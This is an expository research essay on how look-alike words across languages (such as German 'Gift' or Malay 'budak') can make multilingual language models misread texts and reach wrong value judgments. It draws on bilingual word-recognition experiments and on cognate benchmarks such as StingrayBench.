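# Lexical Interference as a Source of Value Errors in Multilingual Language Models

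## How a shared word can lead to a wrong value judgment

Lexical interference is the influence of a word in one language on how a reader understands or judges a word in another. It occurs in bilingual people, and something like it occurs in language models that learn from text in many languages. Thousands of words look the same in two of those languages, and a model stores many word pieces only once for all of them. It may also link differently spelled words that native speakers would keep apart. This is mostly harmless and often helpful. But people now ask models to judge texts as well as translate them, and a single misread word can reverse a model's judgment of whether a comment is toxic or whether somebody in a story acted well.

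In German, *Gift* means "poison" and the word for a present is *Geschenk*, so *Sie hat ihm Gift gegeben* means "She gave him poison." Suppose someone asks a multilingual model whether the woman in this sentence did something kind or harmful. The model first splits the sentence into pieces from a fixed list. One piece is *Gift*, which also occurs in English headings such as "Gift Shop". The model then looks up the numbers stored for that piece, which mostly reflect the English meaning because most of its training text was English. The neighbouring words should correct this, but although *Sie hat ihm* is plainly German, its two pronouns and auxiliary verb fit a present as well as a poison. The last word, *gegeben* ("given"), favours the wrong meaning, since people give presents far more often than poison. The model therefore interprets the sentence to mean that the woman gave the man a present,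 and it answers "kind".

The error in this example comes from misreading one noun, not from the model's values. If the user adds that *Gift* here means poison, the same model answers "harmful". The missing article would also have been a clue to a reader who knew German grammar well, because a present would need one (*ein Geschenk*), whereas poison, like water, does not.

This example is made up, and a large model of 2026 would very probably get such a common word right. *Thank You, Stingray* (Cahyawijaya, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested look-alike words in four language pairs, and most models did best on German and English. The same sequence is more plausible with rarer words and smaller languages.

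### Words that two languages share

Cognates are the harmless kind of shared word. They have a common origin and, as psychologists use the term, the same form and meaning in both languages. In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Dutch and English and gave *winter* as an example of a cognate. Historical linguists require only a common origin, so they also count Malay *bibir* (lip) and Tagalog *bibig* (mouth) as cognates.

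An interlingual homograph is a word that is spelled the same in two languages but has a different meaning in each. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty, 2025) uses *gift* as its lead example. Another is *brand*, which means fire in Dutch. False friends are a broader group that includes all pairs of words that look or sound alike but differ in meaning, even if their spellings differ slightly, such as English *embarrassed* and Spanish *embarazada* (pregnant).

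Loanwords, which are words borrowed from another language, can look the same in two languages with or without sharing a meaning. For example, Indonesian *polisi* means "police" and comes from Dutch *politie*, while Malay *polisi* means "policy" and comes from English.

Some words can't be sorted neatly into cognates and false friends because they have several meanings within one language. Dutch *monster* is a cognate of the English word when it means a monster, but a false friend when it means a sample. Škrjanec and colleagues left such words out of their manipulation. Cahyawijaya and colleagues give a similar example, *pelatih*, which means trainer in both Indonesian and Malay but can also mean trainee in Malay.

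Researchers use these labels differently. Škrjanec and colleagues call identically spelled words "false friends", and Tanwar and colleagues count *blank* and Spanish *blanco* as homographs although the spellings differ. Scores on "homographs" in one study and "false friends" in another may therefore be based on rather different words.

Škrjanec and colleagues list 2,806 words that Dutch and English share in both form and meaning, and 511 that they share only in form. The first group is more than five times as large, so a model that relies on spelling will be right most of the time, at least for two languages this close. Some of the 511 are also hard to confuse in a sentence, because grammar is enough to tell them apart. Dutch *met* and *toe* are function words, like English "with" or "to", while English *met* and *toe* are a verb and a noun.

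Most differences in meaning don't affect value judgments. *Baja* means "steel" in Indonesian and "fertiliser" in Malay, and a model that confuses the two will write nonsense about farming but won't judge anyone wrongly. Words that are offensive in only one of the languages carry more risk. *Banci* is an ordinary Malay word for a census but a derogatory Indonesian term for a transvestite, and *butuh* means "need" in Indonesian but is vulgar slang for the male genitals in Malay. *MICE* (2021), which describes a corpus of emotion words, adds *berang*, which means "angry" in Indonesian and "sea otter" in Malay. A model that applies the Indonesian meaning to a Malay note about sea otters would mistake it for a description of someone's anger.

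### From letters to a meaning in context

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its developers build the vocabulary of tokens before training, commonly with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. The method ignores language, so if the string *Gift* is frequent enough in the pooled sample, it gets a single entry shared by every language that uses it. Words that are spelled differently can also share a token. For example, a vocabulary might contain English *molest* but not Spanish *molestar*, in which case the model receives the Spanish verb as *molest* plus *ar*.

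Every token in the model's vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest version of GPT-2) that training adjusts to help the model predict text. A token that occurs in two languages has only one embedding, so training on sentences from either language adjusts the same numbers. The dominant language, which is the one with the most training data and usually English, causes the most adjustments.

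If that were all, every multilingual model would misread *Gift* in every German text. It is not all, because the embedding is only a starting point. Write $h_i^0$ for the embedding of the token at position $i$. Each layer of the model then adds a correction that it computes from the tokens read so far:

$$h_i^{k+1} = h_i^k + f_k(h_1^k, \dots, h_i^k)$$

At layer 0, *Gift* is represented by the same list of numbers in a German text about a murder trial and on an English shop sign. Some layers later the two lists differ, because $f_k$ has mixed in information from *Richter* (judge) and *Leiche* (corpse) in one case and from "wrap" and "card" in the other. This change is what people mean when they say that a model determines a word's meaning from context.

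The formula also shows that in models that read from left to right, as most text-generating models do, the numbers at position $i$ depend only on what came before. When the model reaches *Gift* in the example, it can use only *Sie hat ihm* and any earlier text, which may well have been a question in English. Later words can still help, but only at later positions, up to the point where the model produces its answer. An early lean towards the English sense may therefore disappear by the end of a long text but remain in a short one.

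A model might also correctly translate the German word *Gift* as "poison" while some of the English word's pleasant associations still affect its value judgment. A translation test would not detect this error, because the model has the word's meaning right.

Ordinary multilingual models have one vocabulary entry per string, but developers could avoid some of this interference by giving each language its own entry for a shared word form. Škrjanec and colleagues trained small Dutch-English models both ways and found that the models mostly kept the two languages separate. Effects across languages arose mainly where a word had a single embedding.

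### What counts as a value error

A value judgment, here, is any verdict that something is good, bad, offensive, harmful or permissible, whether it comes as a score, a label or a sentence. Calling such a verdict wrong normally requires a view about ethics. The following definition gets by without one. Let $V(x)$ be a model's verdict on a text $x$, and let $V(x \mid w = s)$ be its verdict on the same text, in the same language and with the same instructions, after someone has told it that the word $w$ means $s$. If $s$ is the correct meaning, then the model has made a value error when

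$$V(x) \neq V(x \mid w = s).$$

A value judgment is this kind of error if the model would have answered differently had it interpreted the word correctly. This test can show that the model erred about German *Gift* ("poison") without requiring proof that poisoning people is wrong. It also works for questions on which whole societies disagree, such as what grown children owe their parents. The only outside fact needed is what the word means in that text, which native speakers and dictionaries can usually settle.

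This definition does not count bad values as value errors. A model that approves of poisoning has a different and worse problem, but it makes no value error about German *Gift* ("poison"), because correcting its reading of the word would not change its answer.

Adding any note will shift a toxicity score a little, perhaps from 0.41 to 0.43, so researchers have to decide beforehand how large a shift counts. Models also vary from run to run, so in practice researchers compare rates of answers rather than two single answers.

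The definition of a value error also covers errors that do not involve a second language. For example, a model that has never learned a rare Hungarian insult will change its verdict when somebody explains the word, which makes the original verdict a value error without interference. A value error involves interference only if the wrong meaning or weight came from a word in another language.

### Hard cases

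*Budak* means "child" in Malay but "slave" in Indonesian. IndonesianPod101's *Indonesian Teachers Answer Your Questions 2* illustrates the danger of confusing the two with the sentence *Berapa budak di rumah?* A Malay speaker would take this as asking how many children are in the house, while the Indonesian sense makes it a question about slaves. If a model flags the Malay sentence as a reference to slavery and drops the flag on learning that *budak* means "child", the flag was a value error by the definition, and interference caused it. A model could also make the reverse mistake, which is harder to notice, by reading an Indonesian text about keeping slaves as one about raising children and not flagging it.

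The correct meaning of *budak* is what the word means to the writer in that text, and the name of the language is not enough to determine it. According to Wiktionary's entry for *budak*, the word probably comes from a Mon-Khmer word for "slave". The sense "child" is still used in Riau (a province of Indonesia) and in other regional speech, while "slave" survives in Malay as an archaic sense. If a researcher sees the label "Indonesian" on a message from Riau and tells the model that *budak* means "slave", she introduces the error she was looking for. Cases where nobody can establish the writer's meaning should be excluded from the count.

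Spanish *molestar* means "to bother", and hotels in Spain hang *No molestar* on the door handle where English ones hang "Do not disturb". Wiktionary's entry for *molestar* notes that the verb lacks the sexual connotation of English *molest*. A model that treats *me molesta* ("it bothers me") as a hint of sexual abuse, and relents when someone explains the verb, has made a value error. English *molest* can also mean "bother", however. Jowers (2018) explains in *They may not mean what you think!* that courts in England and Wales issue "non-molestation orders" against people who harass or pester a spouse or partner, whereas in American law "molestation" most often means the sexual abuse of children. SpanishCentral's entry for *molest* describes the old sense "to bother" as out of use, but one of its own example sentences forbids visitors to molest the animals in a park. If English interferes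 with *molestar*, the interference comes from the sexual sense of *molest*, which presumably prevails in recent American text.

Larousse translates the Spanish verb *molestar* as "hurt" and "offend" as well as "annoy", so the verb is not always harmless. A model might call *Un hombre molestaba a las niñas en el parque* ("A man was bothering the girls in the park") alarming, and a Spanish parent might agree. This is a value error only if the model is no longer alarmed after being told that *molestar* means "to bother". Otherwise, the alarm came from the scene itself. When there is an error, the parent would still have preferred the first verdict. Removing a value error therefore will not always make a verdict better in the eyes of the people it concerns, because the test compares the model's verdict only with its own verdict after the explanation.

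A model can also reach the right verdict after misreading a word. In *De brand was een ramp voor het bedrijf* ("The fire was a disaster for the company"), a model that takes *brand* in the English sense will interpret the sentence as describing a failed product line. It will still answer correctly that the event was bad for the company, so the sense error causes no value error. Evaluators who check only verdicts will miss such errors, but if they count misread words instead, they will overestimate how much the misreadings affect verdicts.

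A model can understand a word correctly and still judge the conduct it describes by a foreign norm. German *duzen* means to address someone with the informal *du*. A model may know this, read that a defendant did it to a judge, and find it friendly, as many Americans might, although it is disrespectful in a German courtroom. A German reader would have good reason to complain, but this is not a value error, because the model already knew the meaning and explaining the verb doesn't change its judgment. Adding that it is rude to address a judge this way could change the judgment, but that would supply a norm rather than a meaning. The distinction is clear enough for *duzen* but less clear for other words. Indonesian *banci* is an insult, which is surely part of its meaning, so a correct explanation has to include it. A workable rule is that the explanation may state what speakers convey by a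 word, including contempt, but not whether the conduct in the text is acceptable, though some words will be borderline under any rule.

Differences between cultures cause less trouble than one might expect, because the definition compares two verdicts in the same language, before and after a correction, and a real difference of opinion survives the correction. Tanwar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jin and others, who gave multilingual models trolley problems (should one person die to save several?) and found no coherent moral reasoning across languages. Such differences are not necessarily defects. If speakers of two languages really disagree on a question, a model may have learned the disagreement from their writing, and it may have understood every word.

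General weakness in a language is the most ordinary rival explanation for these errors and the easiest to mistake for interference. In *Facebook's Search Interventions*, High found that searches for harmful content were much more likely to bring up a warning screen in English than in Spanish. This could happen without any Spanish word being confused with an English one, because the company may just have covered Spanish less thoroughly. Language models are also weaker in some languages, and they will misjudge texts in those languages for many reasons at once. Interference can be tested by comparing look-alike words with equally rare words that have no look-alike in another language. If the model does as badly on both, the resemblance is not causing the errors.

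### The argument in four premises

The case for taking lexical interference seriously as a source of wrong verdicts runs as follows.

1. Languages share word forms, and models share tokens or internal representations between languages.
2. This sharing sometimes leads a model to give a word the wrong sense, or to shift its moral weight.
3. Some of these errors change the model's verdict.
4. They do so often enough to explain a noticeable part of the differences between a model's verdicts in different languages.

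Few people would dispute the first premise. Researchers credit shared vocabulary with much of models' ability to apply what they learn in one language to another, so the premise is not a criticism. Škrjanec and colleagues cite experiments by Kallini and others (2025) in which models did better at inference and question answering when the languages shared tokens, even if the only shared tokens were false friends. Getting from the first premise to the second requires showing that the same sharing also does harm, and under what conditions.

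There is direct evidence for the second premise, at least for older models. Most of the models that Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested in 2024 scored close to random guessing on false friends. The part of the premise about moral weight is harder to support, because a model can pass every test of word meaning and still make biased judgments.

The third premise does not follow from the second, as the example of the burnt-out Dutch company shows. Testing it requires experiments that record both the sense a model gave a word and the value judgment it reached, and few exist. Cruder tools show that a word can be labelled from its form alone. In *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (2023), a native speaker reviewed machine translations that a search for toxic terms had flagged. In the Catalan translations, the search had wrongly flagged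 the capitalised word *Pet* because it confused it with the common noun *pet*, which is offensive in some contexts. In the Spanish ones, it had flagged *vegas*, which is not toxic. It also missed the English word *idiot* in a Catalan text, where the Catalan insult would be *idiota*. These are only a handful of mistakes, and a term search does not interpret meaning, so another language cannot interfere with its interpretation. A language model can use context, so the Catalan case leaves open whether a model makes the corresponding mistake.

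The fourth premise is about quantity, and a little arithmetic shows how demanding it is. Let $p$ be the share of texts that contain a word at risk, $e$ the share of those texts in which the model misreads the word, and $f$ the share of misreadings that change the verdict. Interference then changes a fraction $p \cdot e \cdot f$ of all verdicts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one text in twenty contains such a word, that the model misreads a fifth of them, and that half of the misreadings matter:

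$$0.05 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.005$$

That is one verdict in two hundred. If the model's verdicts in two languages disagree on a tenth of all texts, and the misreadings occur in only one of the two languages, interference accounts for at most a twentieth of the disagreement. The rest would have to come from foreign norms, real differences between cultures, general weakness, or chance.

The product depends on the language pair. Indonesian and Malay share far more vocabulary than Indonesian and Tagalog, which raises $p$, and Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that models were worse at telling apart the look-alikes of the closer pair, which raises $e$. English and Japanese use different scripts, so look-alikes contribute almost nothing, and any interference has to come from words that a model links by meaning. The fourth premise may therefore hold for some pairs and fail for others. Where it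 fails, the first three can still be true. A Malay speaker whose question about children in the house is flagged as a question about slaves has the same complaint however rare such cases are.

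## How bilingual readers handle words with two meanings

Bilingual people also encounter words like *Gift*, and psychologists have measured the effects for decades. Most now accept nonselective access, the finding that bilinguals activate words from both languages even when reading in only one. A Dutch speaker who reads *room* in an English novel also activates the Dutch word *room*, which means "cream". Readers rarely notice this, so researchers infer the activation from small delays and occasional mistakes.

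Researchers usually study this with the lexical decision task. Letters appear on a screen, and the participant presses one button if they form a word and another if they don't. Experimenters mix real words with invented ones such as *plame* and time each response in milliseconds. To test whether the second language is also active, they compare homographs, which are spelled the same in both languages but differ in meaning, with control words of similar length and frequency that exist in only one of the two. For example, the English word *list* also means "trick" in Dutch, and *milk* could serve as its control. A reader who activated only English would take equally long to recognize both.

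### Same words, different tasks

*Interlingual homograph recognition* (Dijkstra, van Jaarsveld and ten Brinke, 1998) reports three experiments in which Dutch speakers of English read homographs, words spelled the same in both languages but with different meanings. In the first, participants decided whether each item was an English word, and the list contained no purely Dutch words. They took as long to respond to homographs as to control words, regardless of how common the Dutch meaning was, but responded faster to cognates.

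In the second experiment, according to Van Langendonck et al. (2019), the experimenters kept the question but replaced half of the invented words with Dutch words, which required a "no". Participants now took much longer to respond to homographs than to controls, especially when the Dutch meaning was common and the English one rare. In the third experiment, participants answered "yes" to any word of either language, and they responded faster to homographs than to controls.

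That advantage was small. In *The architecture of the bilingual word recognition system* (2002), Dijkstra and van Heuven compared the homographs of the third experiment with whichever controls were fastest. Homographs common in English but rare in Dutch were 9 ms faster than English controls, and those common in both languages were 12 ms faster than Dutch controls. But homographs common only in Dutch were 22 ms slower than Dutch controls, and the delay was 28 ms for those rare in both languages. Readers can therefore respond faster to a homograph than to a rare English control, but more slowly than to a common Dutch one. Responses in tasks like these take roughly 600 ms, so these differences are a few per cent.

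The three experiments used different participants, but a later study repeated the first two conditions within one session. Participants responded to homographs as quickly as to English controls until Dutch words entered the list, and then became clearly slower on the homographs. Their response times for the controls hardly changed, going from 581 to 592 ms, so the Dutch words had not made English harder in general.

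Dijkstra, Moscoso del Prado Martín and colleagues (2005), in *A roommate in cream*, found that Dutch words were active even when the list was all English. They reanalysed an experiment that had used such a list, with 19 students and 42 homographs, and counted each word's family, meaning the longer words built from it, such as *roommate* and *bedroom* for English *room* or *slagroom* (whipped cream) for the Dutch one. The average recognition times hid the influence of Dutch, because they differed little between homographs and controls. But students recognised a homograph faster when its English family was large and slower when its Dutch family was large.

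Readers can also miss a word altogether. In another experiment described by Dijkstra and van Heuven, Dutch-English bilinguals had to press a button only for Dutch words, knowing that some items belonged to both languages. They failed to respond to about a quarter of the homographs that were rare in Dutch, most often when the English meaning was common. Those who had not responded after about 1.6 seconds usually did not respond before the two-second limit. Dutch was their native language, so a common foreign word can cause readers to miss a rare native one.

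### How BIA+ processes the word *room*

Dijkstra and van Heuven proposed the Bilingual Interactive Activation Plus (BIA+) model of these findings. An earlier version was a computer simulation, but it covered only spelling, and they gave only a verbal description of the parts that handle meaning and decisions.

Suppose the Dutch reader sees *room*. Each letter activates every English or Dutch word that has it in that position and suppresses the others. Together, the four letters fully support two entries, English *room* and Dutch *room*, and partly support similar words such as English *roof* and Dutch *rook* (smoke) and *rood* (red). A word's language makes no difference at this stage.

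Each candidate word has a resting activation, a starting level that depends on how often and how recently the reader has met the word. For someone who grew up with Dutch, English words start lower on average. But English *room* is much more common than Dutch *room*, so it may well start higher.

All active words then suppress one another, whatever their language, while activating their own sounds and meanings. Both meanings, a part of a house and a dairy product, are briefly active, though the reader is unaware of the second. Meanings become active slightly later than spellings, and later in the weaker language than in the stronger one. BIA+ therefore predicts that, for equally common words, the first language interferes more with the second than the second does with the first.

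Each entry is also connected to a node that represents its language, which is how the reader knows that a word is English. In the older simulation, these nodes could suppress words from the other language. Dijkstra and van Heuven dropped that idea, partly because readers seemed to identify a word before its language. They also suggested that the nodes might have so little influence because each word sends activation to a single language node, whereas a node would have to divide its activation among thousands of words.

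A separate decision system monitors all this activity and chooses the button. Instructions and expectations affect only this system, which is how BIA+ explains the three experiments of 1998. With an all-English list, the reader has no reason to connect Dutch words with "no", so the cream meaning is active but does little harm. Once Dutch words in the list require a "no", the two meanings favour different buttons. When words of both languages count as "yes", the first meaning to become available can trigger the response. If the English one takes time $T_E$ and the Dutch one $T_D$, the response time depends on

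$$T = \min(T_E, T_D).$$

The average winning time in a race like this is slightly shorter than the faster reading's own average. If the English reading takes 560 or 600 ms with equal probability and the Dutch one, independently, 580 or 620 ms, their averages are 580 and 600 ms, but the winning time averages 575 ms. Dijkstra and van Heuven explain the gains of 9 and 12 ms this way. If *room* had only one entry, its frequencies in the two languages would add up, and every homograph should have been faster than the fastest controls. The delays of 22 and 28 ms are their main reason for giving it two entries.

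### One entry or two?

Lexical decisions are limited evidence for a theory of meaning, because people can often recognise a word without working out what it means. A delay may also come from hesitation between the two response buttons. Poort and Rodd (2019), in *Towards a distributed connectionist account of cognates and interlingual homographs*, therefore asked participants whether two English words were related. In one example, participants saw *angel*, which in Dutch means an insect's sting, for 200 ms, then a blank screen for 50 ms, then *heaven*. The correct answer was "yes", but the two words are related only if *angel* is read with its English meaning.

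In an experiment by Poort and Rodd, 29 Dutch-English bilinguals were 39 ms slower on homographs than on control words and made 4.8 percentage points more errors. Thirty English monolinguals were 14 ms slower and made 2.3 points more errors, so part of the effect may have come from the word pairs themselves. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance in this comparison (p = .058) but was significant in a comparison of homographs with cognates. In a second experiment, 101 bilinguals were 37 ms slower on homographs and made 6.5 points more errors. The delay for homographs is therefore not just a by-product of lexical decisions, and in these experiments it came with more wrong answers about meaning.

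Cognates showed no advantage in either experiment, where the task required a precise meaning. In an earlier lexical decision task by the same researchers, with nearly the same words, bilinguals had been 46 ms faster on cognates and only 8 ms slower on homographs. The delay on homographs seemed longer when the task required a precise meaning, but the difference was only marginally significant.

BIA+ can explain the slowdown if the two entries for *angel* are still suppressing each other when *heaven* appears. Its successor Multilink, which also covers word production, currently cannot, because its designers set the suppression between words to zero and nothing else in the model slows homographs down. Neither model easily explains why cognates showed no advantage, since in both, a shared meaning should speed up recognition.

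Poort and Rodd prefer a distributed connectionist model, a network that represents each word as a pattern of activity across many units rather than as a single entry. *Angel* would have one spelling pattern and two unrelated meaning patterns. When given the spelling, the network moves towards both meanings and takes time to settle on one. English *bark* (of a dog or a tree) poses the same problem to people who know only English. A cognate's meaning patterns largely overlap, so the network quickly gets close to the right meaning. That is enough to decide that something is a word, but the advantage disappears by the time the network settles on an exact meaning.

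Poort and Rodd also tested whether reading a word in Dutch affects how people later respond to it in English. Before the English task of the second experiment, participants read Dutch sentences, for example that only female bees and wasps have an *angel* ("sting"). About 14 minutes later, they were 10 ms slower on homographs they had read in Dutch and 5 ms faster on cognates they had read in Dutch. Neither effect was reliable alone, but the difference between them was. Poort and Rodd argue that if the Dutch and English words have separate entries, strengthening the link between the Dutch spelling and its meaning should not disturb the English word. This argument is not decisive, because in BIA+ recent use also raises a word's resting activation, which would make the Dutch *angel* a stronger competitor.

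The same choice arises in language models. Škrjanec and colleagues' models with one entry per spelling resemble the connectionist account in this respect, and their models with separate Dutch and English entries resemble BIA+.

### The case for selective access

Some researchers have argued that bilinguals can shut out the language they are not using. *Testing for Nonselective Bilingual Lexical Access Using L1 Attrited Bilinguals* (Pu, Medina and colleagues, 2019) summarises the evidence. In one early study, Hindi-English bilinguals recognised a word faster if they had seen it before in the same language, but not if they had seen its translation. Another team recorded the brain activity of Spanish-Catalan bilinguals who had to respond only to Spanish words. The N400, a brain response normally weaker for common words than for rare ones, varied with word frequency for the Spanish words but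 not for the Catalan ones. Catalan words produced much the same response as invented words.

Homographs also once seemed to support this view. In 1989 Gerard and Scarborough found that Spanish-English bilinguals were slow to recognise homographs that were rare in English, even if they were common in Spanish. They reasoned that if Spanish had been active, the common Spanish word should have helped. Conklin and Mauner, in *Investigating Bilingual Lexical Access*, point out that it could equally have hindered, because it competed with the English word and required pressing the other button. They also noticed that the Spanish and English frequencies in that study were much further apart than the Dutch and English frequencies in the 1998 study by Dijkstra and colleagues (2.2 against roughly 0.7 on a logarithmic scale). This could be why the 1989 study found a delay with an English task and the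 1998 study did not, although Conklin and Mauner had to estimate the Dutch-English figures from 6 of the 14 words in each group.

*The processing of interlexical homographs in translation recognition and lexical decision* offers a rival explanation for the missing delay. De Groot, Delmaar and Lupker suspected that some participants had accepted any real word while others had accepted only English words. The Dutch reading would speed up the first group and slow down the second, so the average would show no effect. Conklin and Mauner were not convinced, because chance alone could make some people look faster on homographs and others slower. But De Groot and colleagues also found that homographs caused substantial delays when participants judged whether two words were translations of each other, a task that requires both languages. The delays were particularly large when the less common meaning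 was the right one.

In 2007 Thierry and Wu studied bilinguals who read Chinese and English, whose written words don't look alike. They asked them whether pairs of English words were related in meaning. Some unrelated pairs, such as *train* and *ham*, have Chinese translations that share a character (*huo che* and *huo tui*). This hidden repetition affected the bilinguals' brain responses but not those of English monolinguals. Most researchers took this as strong evidence that Chinese was active during an English task.

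Albert Costa and colleagues offered another interpretation in 2017. When a Chinese speaker learns the English word *train*, it brings to mind *huo che*, which brings up *huo tui*, which brings up *ham*. Because *train* and *ham* are repeatedly active together, they become linked. Years later, one can activate the other without activating the Chinese words. On this account, the first language has shaped the second but is no longer involved when the person reads English.

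Pu and colleagues tested this account with 25 Spanish-English bilinguals in San Diego, all fluent in English, some of whom had partly lost their Spanish. They used pairs such as *egg* and *bone*, whose Spanish translations, *huevo* and *hueso*, are similar. If the links date from the time of learning, later loss of Spanish should not matter, but the participants' brain responses varied with how much Spanish they had lost. This favours nonselective access. It doesn't quite settle the question, because the measure of loss included the age at which people had learned English, and those who learned it early may have had less Spanish to shape their English in the first place.

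The evidence for nonselective access is considerably stronger because it also includes ordinary words. Dutch-English bilinguals are slower to recognise an English word if many Dutch words resemble it, whereas English monolinguals are unaffected. But Costa's alternative could also apply to language models, which could have learned odd associations from one language that persist when a text is entirely in another.

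### When interference fades

Bailey, Lockary and Higby (2023), in *Cross-linguistic influence in the bilingual lexicon*, reviewed a wide range of experiments and concluded that the second language helps almost everywhere and interferes only when words compete. Help and interference can occur together, and an experiment then shows only their net effect. Poort and Rodd's cognates are an exception to the finding that the second language helps, or perhaps the help was too small to detect.

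Interference also depends on the reader. According to Marian and Hayakawa's *Consequences of bilingual language coactivation for higher order cognition* (2025), it is more likely when people use their weaker language, and how active each language is depends on proficiency, recent use and the similarity of the two languages. Words in the same language can compete more strongly than words from different languages. A Spanish-English bilingual who hears *candy* may look at a candle more than at a padlock, even though the Spanish word for padlock, *candado*, also starts like *candy*.

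Most of these findings come from words shown alone or in pairs, and putting a word in a sentence can change the result. Elston-Güttler and Williams, whose work Dijkstra and van Heuven discuss, showed German-English bilinguals the word *gift* and then *poison*. Seeing *gift* made *poison* easier to recognise, so it had activated the German meaning, "poison". When they instead put *gift* at the end of an English sentence, "The woman gave her friend an expensive gift", and showed *poison* a quarter of a second later, they found no significant effect. The sentence had removed the German meaning or weakened it beyond detection.

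A second experiment by the same pair had a different outcome. Participants read about a lawyer who defended his client in court and then saw the word *meal*. German *Gericht* links the two words because it means both "court" and "dish". This time, reading *court* did help participants process *meal*, both in a list and in the sentence. Context apparently suppressed a connection through translation less easily than one through spelling, which is a reason to take lexical collisions between differently spelled words seriously.

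Cognates also lose part of their advantage in sentences, as Poort and Rodd note, but usually not all of it. Even in a single language, context may take a moment to rule out the wrong meaning. In an experiment by Swinney, English speakers who heard about spiders, roaches and other *bugs* also briefly activated the word's "listening device" meaning.

### Judgments that shift without a misread word

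*Gift* and *angel* are pleasant words in English with an unpleasant meaning in German or Dutch, so they could have been used to study value judgments, but the experimenters measured how quickly and accurately people recognised them. A delay of 39 ms shows that a second meaning was active, but not that it changed the reader's opinion of anything, such as the woman with the expensive gift.

People's moral judgments do change with language for another reason. In *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), Costa and colleagues asked whether it is right to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Participants were more willing to push him when they read the dilemma in a foreign language than in their native one, which psychologists call the foreign-language effect. Language made little difference in the milder version, where a switch diverts the trolley.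 This is evidence that participants weren't answering at random in the foreign language, because most people choose the switch in their native language and random answers would have lowered that share.

Costa's group attributed the effect to weaker emotions, because a foreign language feels more distant. Later studies have often replicated the effect, but some have found a smaller one or none, particularly in people who know the second language very well. If that explanation is right, participants may have understood every word, so telling them what "push" means would not change their answers, and the shift would not be a value error. A difference between a language model's moral judgments in English and German is therefore not enough to show interference.

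### What to expect from language models

If models resemble bilingual readers, the relative frequency of the two meanings should matter more than which language is dominant. English should interfere with other languages more often than they interfere with English, because most English words are more common in the training data. But a homograph that is rare in English and common in German could also mislead a model in an English text. Errors should be most frequent where the surrounding words fit both meanings, as in *Sie hat ihm Gift gegeben*, and rarer where the context is more informative. Errors that depend on translation should persist in contexts that prevent errors based on spelling.

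The task should matter too, because a homograph causes people the most trouble when its two meanings call for different answers. A model's verdicts should therefore be least reliable when one meaning is kind and the other harmful. If the result with the Dutch sentences about wasps carries over to models, earlier text in another language could also make the foreign meaning more likely, although the effect was weak even in people.

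The comparison is limited because most of the human findings are delays before a correct answer, while an ordinary language model spends the same amount of computation on each token. Researchers who test models on material from human experiments therefore have to use other measures, such as the probability a model gives to the next word. It isn't obvious how long a reader's delay must be to correspond to a wrong verdict from a model. Readers can also look at a word again, and BIA+ has a decision system separate from word recognition, a division that isn't built into ordinary language models.

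The participants were mostly young, proficient bilinguals, many of them Dutch students who began English at school. They had fully learned their first language before starting the second. Multilingual models usually learn from many languages mixed together, often with far more English than anything else, so they may have no counterpart to the order of learning that Costa's account relies on. Researchers can use human experiments to choose which words and sentences to test, but not to predict how often a model will get them wrong.

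## How well language models tell look-alike words apart

Four studies since 2024 have tested how well language models distinguish cognates from false friends. The better models recognise most cognates, but they also label many false friends as cognates. Some of this is probably lexical interference, but a model that merely favours one answer gets very similar scores, so the results are hard to interpret without knowing how each test works.

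### StingrayBench

Cahyawijaya and colleagues built the earliest of the four tests, StingrayBench, in 2024. It has 705 items: 196 in English and German, 186 in Indonesian and Malay, 165 in Chinese and Japanese, and 158 in Indonesian and Tagalog. Of these, 446 are false friends and 259 are true cognates.

The name comes from *pagi*, which means "morning" in Indonesian and "stingray" in Tagalog. To make a test item from this word, an Indonesian speaker wrote *Pagi ini saya begitu senang* ("This morning I feel so happy"). A Tagalog speaker translated the sentence using *umaga*, the Tagalog word for "morning", and then replaced *umaga* with *pagi*, so that the Tagalog sentence had the word for "stingray" in place of "morning".

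The researchers asked each model two kinds of question. In the first, the model sees both sentences and chooses the more appropriate one, or "both". The right answer for *pagi* is the Indonesian sentence, and for a true cognate it is "both". In the second, the model is told the word and judges whether a single sentence uses it correctly.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues then summarise a model's results for a language pair in two scores. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be its accuracies in the two languages, and treat them as the coordinates of a point. A model that does equally well in both languages lies on the diagonal, at 45 degrees. The cognate bias score is the point's angular distance from the diagonal, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A negative score means that the model favours the first language and a positive one that it favours the second:

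$$B = \frac{\arctan(a_2/a_1) - 45^\circ}{45^\circ}$$

The cognate comprehension score is the point's distance from the origin, divided by $\sqrt{2}$ so that a perfect model scores 1:

$$C = \frac{\sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in Indonesian and 40% of the time in Malay. The angle is $\arctan(0.4/0.8) \approx 26.6^\circ$, so the bias score is $(26.6 - 45)/45 \approx -0.41$, which is a clear bias towards Indonesian. The comprehension score is $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.16}/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.63$.

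Because the comprehension score squares the accuracies, it favors models that are much more accurate in one language than the other. A model with 60% accuracy in both languages has the same average accuracy as the one in the example but a lower comprehension score, 0.60. A model that gets everything right in one language and nothing in the other scores 0.71, while one that gets half right in each scores 0.50. The bias score can also mislead, because a model that guesses in both languages has a bias of zero.

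Several models, including GPT-4o mini and the largest version of Aya-23, had comprehension scores of 0.90 or more on true cognates. All the models had low bias scores on false friends, but most were close to guessing, so these low scores are not evidence of skill. On true cognates, mT0-XXL leaned towards the language with more training data, while BLOOMZ and the Llama 3 models leaned towards the language with less.

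### Close languages are harder

Larger models generally did better on StingrayBench, but not on false friends between Indonesian and Malay. This pair is harder than Indonesian and Tagalog, and weak knowledge of the smaller language can't fully explain why, because training data contains even less Tagalog than Malay. In mC4, a large collection of web text used for training, 0.21% of the text is Malay and 0.03% is Tagalog.

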